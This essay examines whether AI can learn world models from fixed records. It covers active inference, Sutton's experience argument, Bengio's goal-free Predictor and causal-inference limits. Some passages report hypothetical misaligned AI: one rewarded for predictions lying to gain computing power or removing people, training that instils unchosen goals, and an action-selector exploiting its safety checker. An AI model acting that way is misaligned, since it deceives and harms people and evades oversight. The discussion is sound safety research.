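Active inference is based on the free energy principle, the broader claim that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising free energy. *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* calls this an unfalsifiable tautology, but grants that narrower hypotheses about parts of the brain could be true or false.

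*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) makes a more specific criticism, about the Markov blankets that the principle relies on. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens a system off from everything else, so anyone who knows their values learns nothing more about the system by looking outside it. Statisticians use blankets as features of a diagram, but Friston and his colleagues often treat them as real boundaries between an agent and its environment.

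A knee-jerk test shows the difficulty. Neurons in a patient's spine may fire because the patient decides to kick or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. Under the formal definition, the hammer belongs to the blanket around the patient's motor command, as if it were part of the patient's surface. To count the hammer as external, somebody must first decide where the patient ends. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that we can't derive an agent's boundaries from the mathematics without further assumptions, and that we may learn nothing interesting about minds from a formalism that applies so widely.

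Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, deny confusing a diagram with the world. They present the principle as a method for modelling physical things that behave as if they were modelling their surroundings. Seth and colleagues likewise describe it as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis, and say its value lies in the testable models people build with it. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the case that learners must act. Ramstead and colleagues accept that, on one reading of the principle, anything coupled to something else holds a model of it in a "very trivial sense". A principle that applies so broadly doesn't show that a predictor trained on a fixed dataset will learn badly, so that claim needs a more specific argument.

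*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, points towards an argument for this view. Loosely defined Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries between a system and its surroundings, obscure the difference between learning from observation and learning from intervention. To learn what its own actions do, a learner must represent its boundary with the world, so that it can tell what it caused from what would have happened anyway. A learner that reads a log can use the column that lists who did what for the same purpose.

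### Passive AI and genuine understanding

In *Generating Meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Friston apply active inference to current machines. They note that brains and generative AI both learn models that generate predictions. But an organism's model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its actions, because its life depends on them, and the organism constantly tests the model by acting. A language model learns from data that others collected and can't check what it has learned in this way. Pezzulo and his co-authors argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and that passively trained AI therefore lacks the grounding that gives words their meaning for us.

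The argument draws a conclusion about what any learner can do from how organisms work. Animals may well learn what a cup is by reaching for cups, but even an accurate description of how agents learn can't show that a non-agent couldn't learn the same thing another way. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, learned some of the sensory consequences of moving a robot arm from recordings of people moving it. The recordings included failed attempts, which tested its predictions during training.

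Pezzulo and his co-authors could answer that V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't genuinely understand cups. Whether it does depends on what "understand" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that recent image and language systems appear to have some understanding of scenes and language. *The Problem of Meaning* sets a stricter standard, under which the information in a computer means something to its users but not to the computer. It proposes that minimising expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own, but acknowledges the objection that the result might be only a model of an autonomous agent. If understanding requires that something matter to the system, a predictor without goals lacks understanding by definition, though it could still correctly predict what watering does to tomatoes.

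### Perceiving by moving

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë reached a related view without free energy. In *A Sensorimotor Account of Vision and Visual Consciousness* (2001), they argue that to see is to have mastered how sensations change with movement, rather than to build a picture inside the head. When you walk towards a tree, its image grows. When you turn your eyes, the image slides across the retina. If you shut them, you stop seeing the tree but hear its leaves as before. O'Regan and Noë call such patterns sensorimotor contingencies, and argue that they make seeing different from hearing.

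There is good reason to doubt that video alone is enough, because when the image slides sideways, a viewer may be unable to tell whether the camera turned or the scene moved. If the dataset also records the camera's movement, a learner could in principle find the rule relating that movement to changes in the image without having moved the camera. But O'Regan and Noë regard mastery of such rules as a practical skill, and a table of rules might not amount to one.

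One objection is that a person lying still can see perfectly well. The reply is that this person still has the mastery they gained from earlier movement. That is plausible, but it means action is needed during learning, not at every moment of perception. It also leaves open whether the movement has to be the learner's own, which experiments on kittens and infants address more directly.

Some theorists use "action" in a much wider sense. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* proposes that a change in what someone consciously perceives requires active inference, and says that a counterexample would challenge the theory. But it counts almost any policy-guided adjustment of signal strength inside the brain as active inference, and warns that it might be impossible to remove all such adjustments without making the person unconscious. Action in this sense can happen entirely inside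 the brain, so showing that it is necessary wouldn't show that a learner must act in the world.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that agents should learn from long streams of their own actions and the results. They say that recent AI has learned mostly from things people have written or chosen. The best of this material has run out or soon will, and it can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

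They also worry that a machine that learns to reason as people do will repeat people's mistakes. One trained on the thought of three centuries ago, for example, would have explained the world in Newton's terms. In their view, a machine has to make predictions, act and observe the results to find out where its data are wrong. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton added that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it learns nothing from an unexpected response. He also argued that without a goal, no action is better than another.

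Silver and Sutton are right that beliefs need testing, but someone else can run the test, as Ana's neighbour did with the coin. Even if good human writing runs short, laboratories, instruments and robots can keep producing measurements. AlphaProof's checked proofs could train another system that had never attempted a proof. An action may need a goal to count as good or bad, but we can judge a prediction without one by comparing it with what happened.

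A learner's own trials are still especially useful because they expose its own mistakes. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that closing the gripper is enough to hold a cup, its planner will close the gripper in the wrong place, and the record of that failure can be used to correct the model. Human operators seldom produce such data because they already know how to grip a cup. This is a strong reason to collect data by acting on the model's own predictions, but it is not a reason to give the model goals of its own.

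How well a system chooses its evidence also depends on how much it already knows. In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 33 language models to propose scientific hypotheses, once from a fixed set of papers and once with a search tool that let them choose their own. The strongest models gained more than a point on a ten-point scale when they chose for themselves, while the weakest did worse. The hypotheses became clearer, more specific and more feasible, but no more original. These models had already finished training, so the experiment tests how they gather evidence for a task, not how they learn a world model. Still, it suggests that a learner that knows little may do better with evidence chosen for it.

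## Bengio's view: a predictor that learns without acting

Yoshua Bengio thinks a machine could learn a good world model entirely from evidence that others have gathered. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls the Scientist AI. Its core is a network called the Predictor, which is supposed to learn how the world works, including the effects of actions, from a fixed set of records. The Predictor would take no actions while learning and would have no preferences among outcomes.

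His reason is safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that current training methods can give AI systems goals that nobody chose. Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing, which expresses human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people approve of, so it learns to have a certain effect on people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper that sets out the Predictor formally, calls the result "implicit agency".

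### The three pillars of agency

The 2025 paper treats agency as something that comes in degrees and depends on three "pillars". One is affordances, the range of things a system can do to the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. Another is intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

The third pillar, goal-directedness, means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to give accurate probabilities that a photo shows a cat or a dog is not goal-directed, but it would have a preference if its developers artificially gave cats twice the weight of dogs.

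Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these three pillars would prevent most of those dangers. They try to eliminate goal-directedness and restrict affordances by limiting the Predictor to outputting probabilities, while keeping as much intelligence as possible.

In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio illustrated how a system could be intelligent without goals by comparing the Predictor to a climate model, whose forecast is the same whether or not people respond to it sensibly. The comparison shows that a finished model can make predictions without goals, but not that a system can learn a good model without them.

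Bengio and colleagues make a better argument in the 2025 paper, based on how much data learning takes. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. They infer that learning how the world works takes much less data than learning directly how to answer every question about it. Once a system has learned the rules, it can generate its own practice examples, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. So a system that doesn't act could get much of its practice from simulation.

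But programmers gave AlphaGo the rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training on a model's simulations has generally worked less well when the system had to learn the rules too. If a learned model is overconfident, this training leads to "false treasures", successes that exist only in the model. To avoid this, they propose that the system keep track of every plausible theory instead of settling on one.

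### Learning from what people claim

A language model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed either, by the 2025 paper's definition. But it learns what people would say, which can be false or self-serving, while the Predictor is supposed to learn what is true. Anyone can also make the language model behave like an agent by putting a goal in its prompt.

To make this possible, developers would first rewrite the training data, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. They would turn direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements into factual records, and almost everything else into records that somebody said something, with the source and date. The second kind of record can be true even when the claim in it is false. For example, one might say that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward.

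The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might explain a record, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. If the record is of someone claiming X, then "X is true" must be one of the hidden statements. Others might concern that person's motives or where they got the idea.

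Suppose Ana's neighbour tells her that watering tomatoes at noon burns their leaves. Ana had thought this 20% likely. She reckons that a gardener would say it with a probability of 60% if it were true and 30% if it were false, since gardeners repeat a lot of folklore. Her new probability is

P(true | claimed) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%.

The 0.36 in the denominator is the probability that the neighbour would make the claim. A system that imitates gardeners needs only that number, but the Predictor also needs the 33% probability that the claim is true. If a second gardener independently says the same thing, that probability rises to 50%, but if the second gardener is only repeating the neighbour, it stays at 33%, so it helps to record who said what, and when.

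The Predictor's target is the same kind of calculation on an enormous scale:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any records. Pₙ is called the Bayesian posterior. The prior favours theories with short descriptions. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The theories are causal models, and the posterior averages their answers, giving more weight to theories that are short and explain the records well.

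This average matters most when the records don't settle a question. Take the footage of umbrellas and wet pavement that leaves out the sky. One theory is that open umbrellas make the ground wet, in which case opening one gives a 79% chance of wet ground. Another is that something unseen causes both, in which case the chance is 30%. Both theories fit the footage equally well. If they have equal weight, the posterior's answer is

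0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 30% ≈ 55%.

This is still well above the correct 30%, and a prior that favours short theories might increase the error, because the theory without a hidden cause is simpler. But the system can at least report that its theories give different answers, which a model that has learned only the 79% can't do.

The Predictor would therefore remain uncertain where experiments are missing, and someone else would have to supply the data to resolve that uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues require that the dataset, as it grows, eventually reveal as much about the world's causal structure as everything observable could. Sutton wants an agent to find out for itself where its beliefs are wrong, whereas Bengio's proposal leaves that job to whoever collects the data.

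### Requirements without an algorithm

Much of this is a specification for a system that LawZero still has to build. The 2026 paper says what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. Nor does it settle on a training objective. It requires only that the objective J satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q.

The Bayesian posterior must be the only perfect solution. Calculating it exactly would take far too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The 2025 paper suggests using generative flow networks, which learn to produce better explanations proportionally more often. At that time, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in particular fields.

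The design also depends on assumptions that need testing, including that the best explanations of what people say will mostly be facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually cause beliefs, and that a single fact can explain what many different people say. This is plausible for the properties of a chemical compound, for example, but less convincing for subjects on which people mostly repeat one another.

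Bengio's proposal also assumes that the Predictor can transfer the distinction between facts and claims from mathematics and programming, which have plenty of verified facts, to subjects like psychology, which have few. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor needs some verified facts to learn how to state a fact rather than report a claim. If the transfer fails, he expects the Predictor to give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be fairly safe, but a system that is unsure about everything isn't a good world model.

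LeCun might object that statements provide too little knowledge about the physical world. Bengio and colleagues allow statements to include mathematics and computer code of any length, and argue that every known scientific model can be expressed this way. But a theory of how cups slip from grippers could be expressed this way and still be hard to learn. In the 2025 paper, they note that a physicist can predict how water will flow using intuition that the physicist may be unable to put into words, and they expect some of the system's predictions to be hard to explain too.

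### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Consequence-invariant training is the rule meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. Training must never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects its answers have once people use them. This applies to the training objective, the way training adjusts the network and the choice of which saved version to release.

Suppose LawZero trains two versions of a Predictor that answers questions about tomatoes. It is not allowed to keep the version whose answers lead to better harvests. It is also not allowed to release both and keep the one whose forecasts turn out to be more accurate, because a forecaster can become more accurate by changing the world. In the interview, Bengio gives the example of an AI rewarded for making good predictions forever. Such an AI might lie now to get more computing power, or get rid of people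 to make the world easier to predict.

Reinforcement learning and consequence-invariant training treat the same events differently:

| Event | Reinforcement learning for a good harvest | Consequence-invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| The system's advice leads to a good harvest | Makes similar advice more likely | Has no effect on the current training run |
| An old diary shows that watered plants did well | Can help the system find advice that earns more reward | Counts as evidence about watering |
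| Developers choose between two versions | Keep the one that gets better harvests | Keep the one that does better on the fixed data |

The Predictor can still learn what would follow from an intervention. For example, Ana can ask it what will happen if her neighbour stops watering the plants. Training penalises the answer for differing from the Bayesian posterior, whether the answer is that the plants will live or die. The rule restricts only the reasons for which training may favour an answer, so the answer can be about anything, including interventions.

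Bengio and colleagues in fact require training on questions written with do(), including questions about what would happen if the system released a particular answer. Such an intervention may change the Predictor's probabilities for the future but not for the past. They suggest one way to arrange this:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term fits the Predictor's explanations to the records. The second trains its predictions about the future to follow from those explanations. As in V-JEPA 2's training loss, sg prevents errors in predicting the future from changing the explanations.

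The rule also has a stricter, mathematical version. If some possible futures that were equally probable beforehand are swapped, for example by reversing the result of every coin toss tomorrow, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. Bengio and colleagues haven't established whether the two-term objective satisfies this version, and they say it is hard to check from a system's behaviour alone. They use the rule to support a theorem about how rarely training would produce a dangerous Predictor.

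Companies routinely compare versions of a product by how customers respond. A commercial developer that followed the rule couldn't choose its Predictor that way.

### Must a capable system act?

The 2026 paper considers the objection that a competitive AI system has to be active, running experiments, gathering information, asking targeted questions and adapting as it goes. Using tools such as databases and simulators also often involves a loop that looks like planning. If all this requires an agent, the Predictor will either become one or lose out to systems that are already agents.

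Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor doesn't have to be the component that acts. People can act instead, or a scaffold can, which is explicit code around the Predictor that others can audit. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives the example of information search, where separate code would do the searching and a guardrail would withhold any answer with too high an estimated risk.

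The paper sets conditions on using tools:

- A tool may be used only if it reduces the Predictor's error on the current question.
- Its results may serve only as extra context for that question, and any new documents must go through contextualisation first.
- Using it must not train the Predictor to influence the world through its requests.

If the system learns which tools to use, the measure of success must be whether a choice improves the training objective J, not whether it has some desired effect on the world. The Predictor can learn what tools do from records of earlier use.

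In the interview, Bengio made a similar point about learning to act. The Predictor could train on records of what any agent did and what happened next, without having been that agent. V-JEPA 2-AC did this on a small scale when it learned from recordings of people operating robot arms. This is some evidence for Bengio's claim about learning, although V-JEPA 2-AC wasn't trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior and was built to control a robot.

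This reply is convincing about gathering information to answer a question, but less complete about learning from one's own mistakes. Bengio and colleagues concede that training the Predictor on its own interactions, with feedback on the results, falls outside the setting they analyse. Such training would also bring back the pressure to influence the world that they want to exclude.

They do allow a slower alternative. Suppose a scaffold uses the Predictor to control a robot, and the robot closes its gripper too early. That failure can't affect the current training run, but it can go into a larger dataset for the next one as an ordinary record. The next Predictor could then learn from its predecessor's mistake. This is no longer strictly passive learning, because the earlier Predictor influenced what data were available.

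The main drawback is delay, which Bengio hopes to reduce. He said in the interview that the Predictor would currently need retraining or fine-tuning on new data, but could benefit from research on continual learning, in which a system keeps updating as new information arrives. However, the more often the Predictor updates on the results of its own answers, the more its training resembles the interactive training that the 2026 paper excludes. It isn't clear how frequent these updates could be before the safety argument stopped applying.

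Bengio thinks the Scientist AI could compete with current systems. He expects it to cost about as much to train and perhaps to be more capable, because a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was sceptical because AI companies would presumably be investing more in the approach if that were true. Bengio answered that they are too focused on competing with one another to try a different method. Both could be right, and we won't know whether the approach has an advantage until someone trains such a system.

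### From "non-agentic" to agents built on a Predictor

Bengio has become more willing to build agents. The 2025 paper presents the Scientist AI as an alternative to agents, but warns that a user could turn it into one by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. By April 2026, he was describing a controlled version of this as the next step in his research. He told 80,000 Hours that he had focused a lot on predictors without agency, and that he could have explained the idea better, since there is demand for agents.

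In the new plan, a system would use the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates. One danger is that the part that chooses actions would learn to find mistakes in the part that checks them. Bengio would train both parts as a single network and keep the choosing part from favouring actions that the checking part is uncertain about. He says the same kind of mathematics can show that such an agent is safe. However, the 2026 paper does not cover such agents, and LawZero describes them as a subject of current research.

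This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because the 2025 paper already discussed using a Scientist AI, with guardrails, as a starting point for safer agents. It also brings Bengio's plan closer to LeCun's, since both would train a predictor first and then use its predictions to choose actions. Bengio's claim about learning stays the same, because the Predictor would still get its knowledge from records.

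So far, the case for the Predictor is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper doesn't test whether current training methods can meet its requirements, and LawZero's *Research* page of publications lists no results from a trained Predictor. In the interview, Bengio described two planned experiments. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune larger models, which is cheaper but comes without the mathematical guarantee. Both would measure whether the new training makes a model more honest without making it less capable.

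Bengio said that in early work, most of the openly available models his team tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. If so, a drop in scores after Scientist AI training wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had become less capable.

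## What observation alone can and cannot reveal about causes

Bengio's Predictor can learn the effects of actions only if its records contain enough information to work them out. Whether records without any interventions contain enough is a mathematical question that has mostly been answered.

### Two lamps

Suppose a machine has two lamps, X and Y. Each is on half of the days, and they are in the same state on 80% of days. An engineer who watches them for 100 days will see, on average, both on 40 times, both off 40 times, only X on 10 times and only Y on 10 times. We write 1 for "on" and 0 for "off".

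At least three kinds of wiring would produce these figures. X might go on and off at random while Y copies it with a 20% error rate. Y might go on and off at random while X copies it. Or a hidden switch might control both, with X following it exactly and Y copying it with a 20% error rate.

| Wiring | Lamps agree | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | P(X = 1 given do(Y = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
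| Y causes X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden switch causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

If the engineer watches for another thousand days, she will get a better estimate of the 80%, but she will be no closer to knowing the wiring. Timing helps a little, because if X always changes a second before Y, Y doesn't cause X. But a hidden switch could still control both and reach X sooner. Video records the order of events, so a model trained on it can often use that order to rule out backward causation, but not hidden causes.

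Observation does narrow the possibilities. On the 50 days when X is on anyway, forcing it on changes nothing, so Y is still on for 40 of them. If X had been forced on for the other 50 days, Y might have been on for anywhere from none to all of them. So P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be between 40% and 90%, whatever the causal structure.

### Markov equivalence

With more variables, observation can reveal more of the causal diagram, but usually not all of it. In a chain of three lamps, suppose Z copies X and Y copies Z, each with a 10% error rate. All three lamps agree most of the time, but once the engineer knows the state of Z, also knowing X doesn't help her predict Y. The same is true if the chain runs backwards, from Y through Z to X. Diagrams that imply the same independences, as these two do, are called Markov equivalent. These two chains also produce exactly the same observations, but if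 the engineer forces X on, the chance that Y is on is 82% in the forward chain and 50% in the backward one.

Two independent causes of the same effect become dependent once we learn about that effect. A torch fails if its battery is flat or its bulb is broken. These faults are unrelated, but if the torch has failed and the battery is fine, the bulb must be broken. Neither chain has this pattern, so if there are no hidden causes, observation alone can show which way these arrows point.

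Three variables have 25 possible diagrams without feedback loops. These fall into 11 groups of Markov-equivalent diagrams, and only four of the groups contain a single diagram. One of those four diagrams has no arrows, and each of the other three has two independent causes with a common effect. For the rest, *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) aptly describes the arrows, without a causal interpretation, as a "bookkeeping device" for independence.

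### The causal hierarchy theorem

The lamps illustrate a general result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues sort questions into three layers in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). Observational questions are about which things occur together, and interventional questions are about what would follow from do(X = x). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. A layer "collapses" to a lower one if knowing every fact in the lower layer would answer every question in the higher one.

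The theorem is that the layers almost never collapse, meaning that if a causal model is picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution, the probability of picking one with a collapse is zero. Such models do exist, though. For example, if X causes Y and Y always equals X, then experiments settle every counterfactual question about them.

The word "almost" is needed only for counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the interventional layer never collapses to the observational one. For any causal model, they can construct a second model that fits the same observations but predicts different effects from interventions. If the variables in the original are related, the second model has one hidden cause that sets all of them, so changing one doesn't affect the others.

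Two variables can be unrelated in observational data even though one affects the other. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and the recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who don't. The drug may be useless, or it may be that a quarter of all patients would recover only with the drug and none of them takes it. In the second case, giving it to everyone would raise the overall recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

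This limit also applies to models that use summaries instead of raw data. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to higher-level variables, so V-JEPA 2 can't avoid the limit just by predicting compressed descriptions instead of pixels.

People can learn about causes from observations, but only by combining them with data from interventions or assumptions about how the world works. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that learning about causes from observations is impossible. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise define the field as one that needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

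### What can break the tie

The causal diagram is often the most useful thing to know. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and not to others. The drug saves resistant patients but kills the rest.

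In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. A predictor that treated the difference in the records as the drug's effect would predict that the drug raises survival, when in fact it lowers it.

The error arises because resistance influences both survival and prescriptions, but it influences prescriptions only by raising blood pressure. Someone who knows this, and knows that prescriptions and survival have no other common cause, can correct the error with the back-door formula:

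P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

where z is the patient's blood pressure. The formula is the general version of the calculation that gave the right answer about umbrellas and wet ground.

| | Share of patients | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted by share of patients | 100% | 25% | 40% |

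This recovers the effect of an intervention that nobody carried out, but only if the diagram is right and the records include blood pressure. If the doctors had also relied on something they didn't write down, such as how ill a patient looked, the formula could give a wrong answer with no sign of the error in the data. The formula also requires that doctors sometimes break their own rule, because otherwise two cells in the table would be empty.

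Assumptions about noise can sometimes replace knowledge of the causal diagram. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is X plus the roll of a second die. Whatever X is, Y minus X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, so the noise is independent of X. If we instead treat Y as the cause of X, the noise depends on Y, because X must be 1 when Y is 2 but could be any number from 1 to 6 when Y is 7. Only the true direction, from X to Y, fits the assumption that noise is independent of the cause. With straight-line relationships and bell-shaped noise, both directions fit equally well.

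Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that observation is enough to learn any model with continuous variables, straight-line relationships, noise that isn't bell-shaped and no hidden common causes. These are strong assumptions, and they don't help with the lamps, because when one lamp copies the other with a 20% error rate, the observations look the same whichever lamp is the copy. Data also can't always verify such assumptions. Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption strong enough to let us infer counterfactuals from experiments in general is statistically unverifiable.

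A change in circumstances can also help show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose the engineer finds another machine of the same type on which X is on 70% of the time, and Y still agrees with it on 80% of days, whether X is on or off. If X causes Y, the machines differ only in how often X comes on. If Y causes X, Y must now be on 62% of the time, and X must also respond to Y differently, in just the way that keeps the 80% unchanged, which would be an odd coincidence. But this argument assumes that causes usually change separately, and it doesn't rule out a hidden switch that X follows exactly.

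Observation can sometimes reveal a variable's effects when chance changes that variable. In 1969 the United States drew birth dates at random to decide which young men to call up for military service, and economists later used the draw to estimate how service affected earnings. Natural experiments like this are rare, and they cover only the variables that chance happened to change. Researchers must also argue that the chance event affected the outcome only through the variable being studied. If some men stayed at university to avoid the draft, for example, the draw also affected their earnings through education.

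A passive learner can use all of these methods. Each gives the learner causal information that does not come from the observations, and a general-purpose world model would need a great deal of such information.

### How many experiments it takes

Interventions can settle a causal diagram that assumptions leave open. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts the experiments needed to find every arrow among N variables. An experimenter who can set only one variable at a time needs N − 1 in the worst case, when N is more than two. One who can set any number at once needs about log₂(N) + 1, including one in which they only observe.

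The smaller number is possible because one experiment can test many pairs of variables. To find out whether X causes Y, the experimenter must randomise X and leave Y alone. If she randomises both, she learns nothing about the connection between them. She can label eight variables with the binary numbers from 000 to 111. In the first experiment she randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose middle digit is 1, and in the third those whose last digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one member of the pair and not the other. The total is four experiments, counting a period of observation in which she randomises nothing.

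| Variables | One set at a time | Any number set at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 11 |

With 1,024 variables and a limit of 16 manipulated at a time, the formula gives 191 experiments. These figures assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that each experiment runs long enough to show exactly which variables are independent. An "experiment" here means one setup, which may need thousands of trials.

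The experimenter can write down the whole binary schedule before seeing any results. So even where interventions are necessary, the learner doesn't have to choose them as it goes. Using earlier results to choose later experiments can save work in easier cases, but Eberhardt and colleagues show that it doesn't improve the worst case.

### Finding the variables in the first place

So far the variables have been given, but a camera supplies only pixels, so a world model must also learn that there are lamps. Causal representation learning studies how to recover such hidden variables from raw data. Here too, many answers fit the data equally well if the data come from observation alone.

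*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) explains how interventions help. For example, a set of pictures might show two balls, where the position of Ball 1 influences that of Ball 2. A network compresses each picture into a few numbers, then reconstructs the picture from them. Those numbers might be the heights of the balls, but the sum and difference of the heights would work just as well, because either pair can be calculated from the other.

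The researchers then add a batch of pictures in which somebody has fixed the height of Ball 2. They look for a combination of the network's numbers that stays constant throughout this batch. The sum of the heights varies because Ball 1 still moves, but the height of Ball 2 stays constant. Ahuja and colleagues prove that this method recovers the fixed variable, up to a change of units and starting point, if a polynomial formula turns the variables into the picture. They don't need to assume anything about which variables cause which.

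They then measured how closely the recovered variables matched the true ones, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. With data generated by polynomials, one intervention per variable raised the scores from 60–80 to 95–100. With images of balls, one intervention per variable gave scores of only 33–43, while nine gave 81–88.

The method also works without an intervention if somebody selects pictures from ordinary observations in which Ball 2 happens to be at the same height. That is enough to identify the variable, but not to learn what would happen if someone moved the ball.

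Later results work with less convenient interventions but require other conditions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows how to recover two hidden variables, and the causal arrow between them, without assuming that a polynomial relates them to the data. The method needs ordinary data and one intervention on each variable, even if nobody recorded which intervention changed which variable. The interventions must be perfect, meaning that each one cuts a variable off from its usual causes.

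Many real interventions only weaken the influence of a variable's usual causes. A treatment may reduce a gene's activity, for instance, without disconnecting it from the genes that regulate it. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) shows that such imperfect interventions aren't enough to recover the variables or the full causal diagram when the causal relationships are linear. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) finds that they can be enough to recover the diagram when the relationships are nonlinear.

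*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows imperfect interventions on several unknown variables at once, but it requires data from many sufficiently different environments and assumptions about the noise. Its formula requires eight environments even for two variables joined by one arrow.

### Predictors that mistake their own actions for evidence

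These results apply to any model that learns from recordings of people acting. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe what can go wrong when such a model starts to act. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told what the expert knew, correctly learns that whoever opens a box finds a prize.

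The model then has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being in that box. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a "self-delusion". The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, do(open box 1), which carries no information about where the prize was, so the probability stays at one half.

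Further experience may not correct a model that mistakes its own actions for an expert's. In one example, the best arm of a five-armed slot machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, should fall by a factor of three (0.25/0.75). But if the model counts its own pull as an expert's choice, it also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so each failure doubles them. In one simulated run, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and got five rewards. When it treated its past pulls as interventions, it explored more and found the best arm.

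Ortega and colleagues suggest letting the model act during training while an expert reveals at each step what they would have done. This supports having the model act, at least when it has to imitate an expert who knows something it doesn't. The researchers say that recordings alone, however many, are generally not enough for this without assumptions about what the expert knew.

But the problem disappears if the recordings include what the expert knew, and it shrinks if the observations make the hidden fact fairly obvious. So recording the reasons for an action can partly replace an intervention. Labeling records with their source, as planned, would also help the Predictor with a related problem that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model's own text enters its training data and reinforces its mistakes.

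### When imitation isn't enough

Some robot systems predict a video of what happens next and then work out which action would go with it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that, with perfect training on demonstrations, such a system chooses actions in the same proportions as one that copies the demonstrator directly. Predicting the future can still make learning easier, but the system can't learn from that alone what another action would do.

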